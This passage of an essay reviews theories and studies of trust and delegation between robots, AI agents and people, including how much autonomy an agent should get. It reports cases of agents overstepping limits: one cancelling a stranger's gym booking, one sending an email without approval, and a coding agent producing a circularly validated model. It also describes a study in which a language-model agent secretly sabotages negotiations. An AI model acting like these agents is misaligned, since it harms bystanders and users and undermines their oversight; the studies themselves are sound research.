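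Baier's paper also suggests a lesson for designers that applies whether or not machines have goodwill: a trustworthy agent must recognise the limits of what it has been entrusted with. She imagines a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. However kind his intentions, he is untrustworthy as a babysitter, because the parents left him in charge of the child, not the decoration. Baier adds that normal people can pick up the cues that mark such limits. The agent in Melbourne overstepped such a limit, and more goodwill towards its user would not have prevented that.

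## Do the parts of trust tell an agent more than one number?

A designer has to decide whether the robot should store separate beliefs about its colleague's ability and willingness to unload the pallet, or just one probability that she will unload it. If trust is only a probability, it is not obvious why it needs its own name.

### Williamson's argument

Williamson (1993), in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, concluded that economics does not need a separate concept of trust. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, describes one of Williamson's main examples, in which a London merchant banker agreed without a contract to lend a Norwegian shipowner the £200,000 he needed to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs. The sociologist James Coleman regarded this as a clear case of trust, but he also explained it as a bet that a rational banker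 takes if the odds of repayment are better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

Williamson replied that the bet fully explains the loan. The bank knew more about the shipowner than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him, so the loan was worth the risk. Adding that the banker trusted the shipowner is redundant, and it may mislead by suggesting that the banker acted on warm feelings rather than calculation.

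Williamson calls a decision calculative when the parties know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, take precautions that are worth their cost, go ahead only if they expect to gain, and choose the partner who offers the largest gain. The warehouse robot's decision rule fits this description closely. Williamson calls calculative trust "a contradiction in terms" and reserves the word "trust" for personal relationships in which people do not monitor each other, tend to forgive, and treat the relationship as a whole.

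Cohen shows that the argument also applies to the definition of Mayer and colleagues, because a willingness to be vulnerable that rests on a favourable expectation is still a willingness to bet. It applies however the expectation arose, so a banker who lends on a gut feeling is also betting. Cohen himself defines trust as reliance on another's commitment, much as Hawley does, and allows that someone may have calculated reasons for relying on it. *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too* answers the argument differently, by claiming that a calculating truster can still be open to betrayal when it faces uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, rather than mere risk.

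Both replies justify using the word "trust" in business. A robot's designer has a more practical question, which is whether the robot would do its job any worse if it kept only the probability and discarded the other parts of trust.

### Two colleagues with the same score

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that if trust were only a subjective probability, we should drop the concept. They object to that view because the probability must be based on something. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man from his son's school. The father asks his son about the young man's character and upbringing, rather than for the probability that he will assault her. The colour of the young man's car doesn't interest the father. A theory that contains only the probability cannot explain why some of these facts matter and others do not. It also doesn't suggest how to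 change the probability, for instance by training somebody or getting a promise from them.

Their case of the expert with a bad lift and the newcomer with a good one adds the claims that equal probabilities can call for different decisions and different remedies. A second warehouse example illustrates both claims with numbers.

Suppose the robot has two colleagues, Vera and Tom. Vera is able to unload a pallet in time with probability 0.9 and willing with probability 0.5, and for Tom the two probabilities are swapped. If ability and willingness are independent, the degree-of-trust formula gives 0.45 for each of them. With the stakes used earlier (10 for a success, −8 for a failure, 3 if the robot does the job itself), relying on either is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 8 = 0.1, so the robot should unload the pallet itself. If it can't do anything to improve these odds, it has no reason to prefer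 Vera to Tom, and the single number is all it needs.

Now the robot can wait at the bay until 11:20 before it leaves for the distant stock. If nobody has started by then, it still has the forty minutes it needs to do the job alone. Most of Vera's failures are of this kind, because she never starts when she is unwilling. Tom usually fails by starting and then running out of time, when it is too late for the robot to step in. If waiting carries no penalty, relying on Vera is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 0.05 × 8, or 5.6. Relying on Tom is worth 0.45 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 − 0.45 × 8, or 1.2. The robot should now leave the pallet to Vera but not to Tom, although they are still equally likely to finish it. Castelfranchi and Falcone are therefore right that equal probabilities can justify different decisions, at least when different causes lead to failures with different losses.

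Their claim about remedies also holds up. Suppose that instead of waiting, the robot can offer to do one of the person's errands, which makes them more willing, or bring a lifting aid, which makes them more able. Using either remedy subtracts 1 from the robot's payoff and raises the relevant probability from 0.5 to 0.9, or from 0.9 to 0.95 if it was already high.

| What the robot does | Value of relying on Vera | Value of relying on Tom |
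|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Offers to do an errand | 5.58 | −0.45 |
| Brings a lifting aid | −0.45 | 5.58 |

A robot that knows the parts chooses the right remedy and gets 5.58. A robot that knows only the single number, 0.45, and considers either cause equally likely expects about 2.57 from either remedy, so it keeps the pallet and gets 3.

This advantage depends on the robot having time for only one remedy. If it could do the errand and bring the lifting aid, the pair would be worth 5.39 with either colleague, and a robot that knew nothing about causes would lose very little. Knowing the parts helps most when remedies take a lot of time or resources, or when the robot cannot try them all.

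### A probabilistic model with several variables

A defender of the probabilistic view can accept all of this, since every figure in the example is a probability and the robot can keep more than one.

Suppose the robot records whether each person starts a pallet as well as whether they finish it. Out of 100 pallets, Vera starts 50 and finishes 45, while Tom starts 90 and finishes 45. The beta estimate from finished pallets alone is 0.45 for both. If the robot applies the same formula first to starts and then to finishes among the started pallets, it gets 0.50 and 0.88 for Vera, and 0.89 and 0.50 for Tom. It can therefore estimate both parts by counting, without modelling anyone's mind.

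The agent did have to know that starts were worth recording. A list of finished and unfinished pallets looks the same for Vera and Tom however long it gets. Somebody has to suggest the extra variable, and a theory of what makes people act is a good source of suggestions. Starts are also an imperfect measure of will, because a willing person who doubts that she can finish may not begin.

The remaining difference is clearest when something happens for the first time. Suppose a supervisor announces that whoever clears the bay may leave early. The robot's counts include no pallets unloaded under that rule, so from the counts alone it has no reason to change its estimate for Vera. If it believes that she holds back because she gets nothing out of the work, it can predict that she will now start more often, but if it believes that she is too busy, it should expect little change. A probabilistic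 model could include a variable for her reasons, but each such addition brings it closer to a numerical version of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, whose own formula already multiplies separate estimates.

The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. They still differ on whether the variables should stand for beliefs and intentions, and on whether the better predictions justify the extra data that more variables need. Williamson could accept everything in the table and keep his conclusion about the word "trust", because it applies to any calculation, including one with four factors.

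### Simulated trusters

Falcone, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi (2005), in *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness*, compared three kinds of simulated agent that chose others to do their tasks. One chose at random, a statistical one judged others only by their past performance, and a cognitive one considered their ability, their motivation and the effect of the environment. The cognitive agent did best in the experiments. But it also had more information, so its success may reflect that information rather than a better way of organising it. A fairer comparison would have included a statistical learner with access to the same facts.

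Hübner and colleagues report that every property of the trustee in their definition of trust was useful to their art-appraising agent. But the agent combined capability and intention into a single belief, so its results cannot show that separating them is useful.

### What carries over to a new task

Knowing the parts should also help when the job changes. If the next pallet holds parcels so light that anyone can unload them in time, only willingness matters, and the estimates become 0.5 for Vera and 0.9 for Tom. Tom's estimate is above the robot's break-even point of about 0.611, so the robot should leave this pallet to him. A robot that carried over the old score of 0.45 would keep the job.

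Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, tested whether people reason in this way about robots. They had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In each round a player could let the drone choose where to go or give up 3 points to take control. The drones varied in capability and in how much risk they took. For example, a highly capable drone succeeded in 66% of thunderstorms and a less capable one in none.

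Players first watched the drone search for targets, then decided whether to let it make maps and fight fires, without seeing how those jobs turned out. Mapping needed the same skill as searching, taking photographs in bad weather, but involved a different choice of aims. Fighting fires needed a new skill but involved the same choice between safe and risky options. The players' judgments of capability and of intention carried over separately to the new tasks. Their overall trust was closely related to both judgments, but was not enough to predict whether they would hand over control. Players who thought a human was operating the drone reported more trust than those who thought it was a robot, but did not always delegate more.

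This is the most direct evidence that people use the parts as well as the total. But "intention" in this study meant what the drone was aiming for, while Castelfranchi and Falcone use "willingness" to mean whether an agent will do the job at all. The study also examined how people decide and did not test whether they would have scored worse with only one number in mind.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, looked at capability alone. Their 32 participants watched a real household robot and a simulated self-driving car either succeed or fail at two tasks, then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine with other tasks. For the household robot, ratings for a task of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, differed from the rating for the observed task by 0.28 points on average. The difference was 1.78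 points for a different kind of task, such as crossing a room. People who had seen the car manage a hard manoeuvre tended to trust it with easier ones, but not the reverse.

Scores on a standard questionnaire about general trust in the robot had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with these ratings for tasks like the ones people had seen, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of another kind. Soh and colleagues therefore modelled trust as a function that gives each task its own value. Their model uses the words that describe each task to place similar tasks near one another, and success at one task raises trust most for the tasks nearby. When predicting trust in tasks left out of its training, the model had an average error of 0.156 for the household robot and 0.163 for the car, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with one trust value for all tasks had errors of 0.195 and 0.222.

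The word descriptions have limits. After a robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model sensibly predicted more trust in the robot's ability to follow a path (0.81) than to pick up a banana (0.61), but it also predicted a trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon".

These results are evidence against using a single trust score, but they do not favour the cognitive view over its rival. The model contains no beliefs about anyone's will, and much of it is ordinary Bayesian statistics. It splits trust by task, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone split it by cause.

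People do not judge an assistant entirely separately on each task either. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a scripted AI assistant that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

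For every ten extra points of belief in the assistant at the end of one task, people started the next task with three to four extra points. They would have carried over all ten if they had kept one score for the assistant, and none if they had kept a separate record for each task. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational standard, which seems too strict, because people may reasonably assume that a system that is good at one task tends to be good at others. That assumption was misleading in this experiment because everyone met all three levels of accuracy, so the remaining two tasks averaged 45% after the task at 90%, and 75% after the task at 30%.

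Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. With the beta estimate's usual starting point, for instance, one correct answer should raise an estimate from 50% to 67%, but someone who updates at the rate Biswas and colleagues measured would reach only about 59%. People who thought the assistant more accurate let it answer more often, while those more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

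### Spotting a saboteur

Software agents can also learn about one another over many encounters. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), using TASMAN, a series of negotiations between five language-model agents. The agents have to agree on the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent wants every negotiation to fail but hides this behind plausible objections. Some of the honest agents are "hard bargainers", which hold out for more than the minimum they could accept. Every game has at least one deal that would satisfy all four honest agents, so they could pass it without the saboteur.

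After each game the agents score one another between 0 and 1, and these scores are all that they carry into the next. The researchers compared three ways to produce them:

- *Beta score.* The language model counts each agent's helpful and unhelpful acts, and the beta formula turns the counts into a score, with some forgetting.
- *Rubric.* The model rates five kinds of behaviour: casting the vote that sinks a deal, making proposals that others accept, rejecting what nearly everyone else supports, making proposals that only just fail, and voting against one's own stated priorities. It then combines the ratings.
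- *Free judgment.* The model picks its own criteria. It mostly chose consistency and willingness to compromise.

All three methods exposed the saboteur quickly. In the games with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Averages over the full twenty-game series show that the best method depended on the model.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
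|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Free judgment | 98% | 75–89% |

The plain beta score was never the best, but it was the only method that worked well with both models. A language model still had to decide which acts were helpful, so this result doesn't fully show that counting works better than judgment.

Yet the scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals under any method. In many failed games, an honest agent proposed a deal that every honest agent could accept, but the saboteur voted against it, and so did one hard bargainer who hoped for something better. Those two votes defeated the deal. In games with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of the failed games for Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48% for Grok agents. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8%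 of cases that the saboteur's vote made its own vote decisive.

Explicit instructions on how to use the scores helped Grok. In games with one hard bargainer, its agents reached a deal 45.5% of the time without any scores, 35.5% with beta scores alone and 68.5% with beta scores and instructions. To find out why, Sarker and colleagues gave agents with instructions the scores that agents had formed without instructions. Agreement was 66.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better use of the scores rather than from better scores. The instructions needed informative scores to have their full effect. Agreement was 49.0% with every score fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% with random scores.

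Gemini gained less, even though its free judgments were the most accurate. When a Gemini hard bargainer cast the vote that blocked a deal, it had ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74% to 94% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

TASMAN does not directly test the value of the parts. The rubric's five measures describe behaviour, not ability and will, and all three methods reduce their findings to one score before anyone votes. The failures suggest that such a score leaves out information voters need. A score of 0.42 means that an agent is doubtful, but a voter needs to know that this agent will reject whatever anyone proposes. This belief is about the agent's will, and it implies that the deal now depends on everyone else. When instructions led Grok's hard bargainers to accept an offer, they cited the saboteur's continued blocking in 62% of cases, up from 35% without instructions.

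### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares agents that receive the same evidence and differ only in how they represent trust. A decisive experiment would compare at least four agents: one with a single score for each partner, one with a separate score for each task, one with several variables found by statistics alone, and one with explicit beliefs about ability, intention and reasons. All four would see the same events, use the same rule to compare costs and benefits, and earn points for work done.

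Their partners would include many pairs like Vera and Tom, who succeed equally often for different reasons. The partners should be people, or agents that another team built. If the experimenters simulated the partners by multiplying ability by willingness, the agent that assumes this structure would have an unfair advantage.

In the simplest round, the agents could only hand over a task or keep it, and every failure would be equally bad. The single score should do as well as anything else here. If the agent with explicit beliefs still did better, the experimenters should suspect that it had more information or better tuning. The next round would add unfamiliar tasks and remedies that take too many resources to try all at once. If the single score still did as well, the parts would be unnecessary, and Williamson's advice would be sound for machines.

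A final round would give the partners a new reason to act, such as a promise or a reward that none of the agents had seen before. If the statistical agent adapted as quickly as the one with explicit beliefs, designers would need several variables but not a theory of mind. The cognitive view would justify its extra complexity if explicit beliefs led to better choices on the first few pallets, before the agents had any results to count.

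## Should trust decide how much an agent does alone?

Once the robot has decided to rely on its colleague, it must decide how much to leave to her. It can ask her to clear the bay and let her choose how, or it can tell her where to put each box. In their 1999 paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi argued that trust also determines this choice. Adjustable autonomy means that how much an agent decides for itself can change during the work.

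### Fixed steps and open means

In closed delegation, the truster specifies every step and the trustee only carries them out. In open delegation, the truster specifies a result, such as a clear bay, and the trustee works out how to achieve it. A truster can also leave open whether to act at all, as when a supervisor tells the robot to clear the bay "if necessary". Most requests fall in between. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own movements.

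Sometimes the truster has little choice but to leave part of the method to the trustee, who has the local knowledge. From the far end of the building, the robot cannot see that the rack beside the bay is full. If it gave its colleague a fixed list of steps ending at that rack, the plan would fail.

Open delegation requires trust in more of the trustee's abilities. The robot must trust its colleague to find a workable plan, choose between alternatives, get the equipment she needs and check her own work. If it trusts her to lift boxes but not to plan, it can plan the task and give her the steps. It can also let her plan and come back to check the work itself if it doesn't trust her to do that.

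According to *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001), either the truster or the trustee can later increase or reduce the trustee's autonomy. The truster does so after what Falcone and Castelfranchi call a crisis of trust. For example, the robot may find boxes stacked across a fire door and give fixed instructions for the rest. The trustee does so when it has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the truster has.

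Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between plans, the more likely it is to do something the truster didn't expect.

### Doing less, more or something else

Suppose the colleague now delegates a task to the robot, asking it to unload a pallet onto the rack beside the bay because a lorry needs the bay at noon. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2024), in *Redefining User Expectations*, list seven levels of help that an agent can give in response to such a request. Any of them can serve her or turn into harmful interference.

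| Level of help | What the robot does | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sub help: part of the task | Unloads half the boxes | She was counting on a clear bay, and the lorry has to wait |
| Literal help: exactly the task | Unloads every box onto the rack | The rack is too weak, which she did not know |
| Over help: the task and more | Also takes away the empty pallet | Somebody needed that pallet for outgoing goods |
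| Critical help: the same result by a different plan | Moves the loaded pallet to the next bay | Another lorry is due there |
| Critical sub help: part of the result by a different plan | Pushes the loaded pallet aside, which frees half the bay | The lorry does not fit |
| Critical over help: the result and more, by a different plan | Moves the loaded pallet to the next bay and brings out the goods for the noon lorry | The goods block an aisle |
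| Hyper-critical help: a different goal of hers, in place of the task | Leaves the pallet and rescues vaccines from a failing cold room | Somebody is already moving the vaccines, and the lorry has to wait |

Whether help is harmful depends on more than its level. Moving the pallet to the next bay is good help if that bay is free all day. Even literal help can do harm, since people sometimes ask for things that defeat their own purpose.

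Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most such initiatives to cause no real conflict, because the agent means to help and the person has usually entitled it, openly or tacitly, to use its judgement. But the person may object if the help endangers her goals, either because the robot changed its part of a larger plan without coordinating with the others or because its action may not have the results it expects. She may also object that the robot had no right to change the task, even if the change worked. For example, a supervisor who assigns the bays could reasonably object to a robot that reassigns them.

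A message prevents much of this harm. The colleague needs fifteen minutes to unload a whole pallet, so if the robot tells her at 11:30 that it will unload only half, she can easily finish the job. The robot can also propose a new plan before carrying it out, which takes a little time but lets her mention the other lorry.

These conflicts are all between the agent and the person it helps, but an agent can also harm other people. In trying to help its user, the agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking went beyond his request and harmed someone who had delegated nothing to it. An agent that looks for its user's deeper goals therefore also has to look for other people's, or helping its user more may mean interfering more with everyone else.

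### Checking on the trustee

An agent that delegates a task also has to decide who will check that it gets done. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, this may be the trustee, the truster, a third party or nobody. If the colleague reports that the bay is clear, the robot has to trust her report, and if a supervisor looks, it has to trust the supervisor. If the robot drives back to see for itself, it needs neither kind of trust, but it has less time to fetch stock.

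A check can take the place of trust in someone's willingness. In the earlier example, Vera was able but often unwilling, so the robot should not have relied on her without a check. Once it could wait to see whether she had started by 11:20, it was worth leaving her the pallet, although the robot trusted her no more than before.

Checks can also raise trust. Someone who expects the robot to check at 11:20 may be more likely to start the task, and a run of good results is evidence of her ability, but weaker evidence of her willingness, because she may have worked only while the robot was watching. Mayer and colleagues define trust as holding whether or not the truster can monitor the trustee, so a record made entirely under supervision does not show whether that kind of trust would be justified.

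Finally, checking on someone can make them less reliable. With the robot's original degree of trust in its colleague, 0.616, relying on her is worth about 3.1 without a check, and a check at 11:20 should raise that to about 4.2. But suppose she resents being watched. She starts while the robot is there but is more likely to give up after it leaves, so her persistence falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The value of relying on her then drops to about 1.8, and the check can't detect the problem because she gives up after it. Before adding a check, a designer therefore needs to know how people will respond to it as well as which failures it detects.

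### A museum guide that departs from the request

Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Collaborative Autonomy*, built a program that lets a robot choose its level of help. The robot builds a profile of the person, attributes goals and beliefs to them, takes account of the surroundings, and uses all this to narrow or widen the task. In a pilot study with 26 people, Nao, a small humanoid robot, played a museum assistant who had to find each person the most suitable exhibition. A pilot of this size can show that the program works with real people, but it gives only a rough idea of how much they like it.

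The later study by Cantucci, Falcone and Marini had 84 participants, all visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. The robot Nao asked each participant which artistic periods they liked and disliked, how much detail they wanted and how much crowding they could tolerate. It then showed them two virtual tours on a screen. The program simulated crowded rooms by adding visual noise to the pictures and background noise to the robot's descriptions.

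On the literal tour, the robot chose the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. On the critical tour, it could include important works from other periods, and it took account of crowding and the periods the visitor disliked. Every visitor took both tours, and about half started with the literal one. After each tour, they rated their satisfaction with the tour and with the robot's choice from 1 to 5, and their surprise from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

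| Average rating | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's choice | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise | 3.25 | 3.49 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Visitors liked the critical tour more, but were less satisfied with the robot for choosing it. This fits Falcone and Castelfranchi's point that people may object to an initiative even when it turns out well.

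The wording of the question may explain part of this result, though. Visitors rated their satisfaction with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed", which invites a lower rating for any tour that departs from those habits. Crowding may help explain the other result. The critical tour took the simulated crowds into account and the literal tour did not, so visitors may have preferred the critical tour because they could see and hear better. A robot could have avoided the crowds without leaving the visitor's favourite period.

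The order of the tours also mattered. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, report that only visitors who took the critical tour first were significantly more satisfied with it than with the literal one. Those who took it second rated the two tours about the same. In their discussion, however, they say that the finding did not depend on order. Visitors may have enjoyed whichever tour came first more, perhaps because they were fresher, which would have added to the advantage of critical help in one group and cancelled it in the other.

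The experiment supports giving a robot some freedom to interpret a request when a poor choice wastes only a few minutes. It did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether trust should determine how much freedom the robot gets.

### Trust and the wish to delegate

People already give language-model agents very different kinds of work. Among the experienced users surveyed in *Babysitting AI Agents*, 84% used them to build software features, 70% to analyse data and 55% for administrative tasks.

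People's stated preferences fit the view that trust decides how much they hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of a task they wanted an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Each person rated nine of 45 scenarios. Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). After the researchers controlled for many other factors, ratings rose by about 0.47 points for each extra point of trust in the agent on a five-point scale, while concern about privacy made no measurable difference.

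Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a person keeps some control. Some respondents asked to approve an appointment or a major change before it took effect. But only 8.8% of written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision, while 48% asked the agent to carry out the task itself. The survey also measured both trust and the wish to delegate in a single sitting, using imagined situations, so it cannot show that trust causes delegation.

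In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students worked through sixteen tasks in a web application, such as creating posts and deleting users. Some had only the ordinary menus, some could also use an AI assistant, and some were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Students with the assistant clicked less but did not work significantly faster.

The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task both for reading records and for the riskier operation of deleting them. About half the variation in how much they used it came from differences between people. Dizon and colleagues suggest that some people may be more inclined to trust machines, but they did not measure trust. They also consider the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages does not show how carefully somebody used the assistant. Deleting the wrong record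 would also have had little consequence, since the researchers had built the application for the study.

### Finishing more and understanding less

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent. The participants had thirty minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm. Their data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that record. Given only the task description, the agent constructed the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but that figure did not measure how well it predicted who would actually leave.

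The researchers rated how much the person or the agent led each session. People who delegated more produced more complete work (a rank correlation of 0.59), but understood it less (0.73). Two designers completed every part of the task but scored zero on questions about what they had produced. The time limit probably increased this contrast, since letting the agent run was the quickest way to finish.

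According to the paper's abstract, those who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The detailed results give weaker support for this. Work from sessions that ended mainly in a finished product averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for sessions that ended mainly in understanding, and the paper reports no significant correlation between delegation and validity. Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 had the circular flaw in it. None of those 11 noticed, including four experts in data science.

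Participants who began with more trust in AI ended up more confident in their work, but it was no more complete or valid than other participants' work. Seven of the 12 novices delegated more to the agent than they had said they usually would, even though the task was unfamiliar to them. The designer who trusted AI least said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She still delegated work to the agent because she lacked the skills to do it herself.

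Keeping people involved in an agent's work does not necessarily correct their trust in it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

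Participants also said whether they trusted the plan and its execution to give the right result. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that deserved top marks or distrusted one that did not. Involvement helped people repair flawed plans and mistaken actions, but it did not improve the calibration of their trust, perhaps because wrong plans often looked plausible. It also took more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and made some plans worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and participants did not risk their own money. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

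### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, the program from the gym case, for five tasks. The agent looked up a payment deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, both on five-point scales.

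For the email, average trust was 3.10 and the average wish for approval was 4.65. For the other four tasks, trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 and the wish for approval was between 2.40 and 2.85. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for people's regret that an agent acted without their authorisation, even when they are satisfied with the result. It also appeared on a smaller scale in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file.

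Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. The assignment check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the easy ones. However, the agent only identified a file in that task, and the student could still decide what to submit. The email task also received the lowest rating for success (3.70, compared with 4.30 or more for the others), so some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to weaker work. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate reversibility from the other differences between the tasks.

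### Stakes, reversibility and permission

These results lend some support to the rival view that an agent's freedom to act alone should depend on how serious an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the agent has permission to affect the people concerned. On this view, a user's trust in the agent does not give it any extra freedom.

One argument for this position is that people often misplace their trust. The professionals' trust in AI did not predict the quality of their work, and people followed a robot through smoke after watching it fail. Designers can usually judge whether sending an email can be undone more easily than whether an agent deserves trust.

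Another argument is that trust in an agent does not give it the right to act. However carefully the robot repacks boxes, it needs the customer's permission to open a private parcel, and the supervisor's trust cannot replace that permission. This argument seems right, and Castelfranchi and Falcone could accept it. They already allow that a person in charge may object to an initiative that works, and their limit on acceptable damage rules out some actions however much the agent is trusted.

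One objection to this position is that it treats a proven agent like a new one. Each request for approval interrupts somebody, and people who review an agent's work often miss its mistakes. A design that ignores trust may therefore take up a lot of people's attention and give little protection.

A simple calculation shows how the two positions fit together. Suppose a request for approval takes up attention worth 0.5, and the person who reviews it catches 80% of the agent's mistakes. Asking is then worthwhile if

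(1 − degree of trust) × 0.8 × loss from a mistake > 0.5

The table applies this to three possible mistakes. The last column shows how many successes in a row would justify letting a new agent act alone, based on the beta estimate.

| Mistake | Loss | Degree of trust needed to act alone | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box goes on the wrong rack, and someone moves it | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| The lorry has to wait | 8 | 0.922 | 11 |
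| A shipment of medicine spoils | 800 | 0.9992 | 1,279 |

The loss a mistake would cause determines how much trust the agent needs, and that loss is smaller when someone can reverse the mistake. When the possible loss is very small or very large, a rule based on stakes alone works well. Almost any agent can be left to shelve boxes, and hardly any will have the record needed to handle medicine without approval. Trust makes the most difference between these extremes, where such a rule would either make an agent that has proved itself keep interrupting people for approval or give the same freedom to one that has not.

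The degree of trust needed also depends on the quality of the review. If the reviewer catches only 20% of mistakes, the trust needed for the lorry falls to about 0.69, because approval then prevents few of them. For the medicine, the better response to such a weak review would be to improve it or keep the agent away from the job. Permission determines which actions the agent may consider, and is not part of this calculation.

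### Comparing the policies directly

The existing studies can't settle which of these positions is right, because they record what people want and do, not which policy gives better results. Pochampally and colleagues propose an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility to others separately while keeping the stakes the same. That would show what makes people want to give approval, but researchers would also have to count the losses under each policy to find out when an agent should ask for it.

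Researchers could randomly assign teams to agents that follow different policies for when to ask for approval. One policy would consider only an action's stakes and reversibility, another would consider only the agent's record, and a third would combine the two as in the calculation above. All the agents would stay within the same permissions. The researchers would measure the work completed, the number of interruptions, the mistakes that reviewers missed and the losses to everyone affected, including people outside the team.

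The agents would need to differ in reliability, and some should get worse after a long good record, because a policy based on trust is most likely to fail then. If the combined policy led to fewer interruptions than the one based on stakes and reversibility, without greater losses, designers would have a good reason to let trust influence an agent's freedom. If it led to greater losses whenever a reliable agent got worse, the simpler policy would be safer.

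The researchers could test Falcone and Castelfranchi's more specific claim by adding a policy with separate trust scores for planning, carrying out the plan and checking the result. If an agent planned badly but carried out plans well, its team could then have a person write the plan and leave the rest to the agent.

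## Can machines trust people and each other well?

Researchers have studied people's trust in machines far more than machines' trust in people. But a robot that relies on a person also needs to judge accurately how far to trust them. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla, 2020) describes a robot that unscrews an electric car's battery after a person has positioned it. If the battery is the wrong way round, the robot may drive its screwdriver into the battery's modules. The robot won't check the battery first if it trusts the person unconditionally, but if it never trusts anyone, it will check every movement and slow down the work.

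Artificial trust is a machine's computed trust in a person or another machine. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) credits the term to Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 to distinguish a machine's trust from a person's. Having a separate term lets engineers design a machine's trust without having to copy human psychology.

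### Matching people to tasks

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' model compares a person's estimated capabilities with the demands of a task. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the idea.

Suppose the robot believes that the heaviest box its colleague can safely lift weighs between 15 and 25 kilos, and considers every weight in that range equally likely. The probability that she can safely lift a box is 0.7 for 18-kilo boxes and 0.2 for 23-kilo boxes. She then safely lifts a 20-kilo box, so the range narrows to between 20 and 25 kilos. The robot's trust in her rises to 1 for 18-kilo boxes and 0.4 for 23-kilo boxes, although it hasn't seen her lift either weight.

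The beta estimate cannot do this because it counts successes and failures without accounting for how hard each job was. But the robot needs information about what a job demands to make the comparison, and that is easier to get for lifting boxes than for calming an angry driver.

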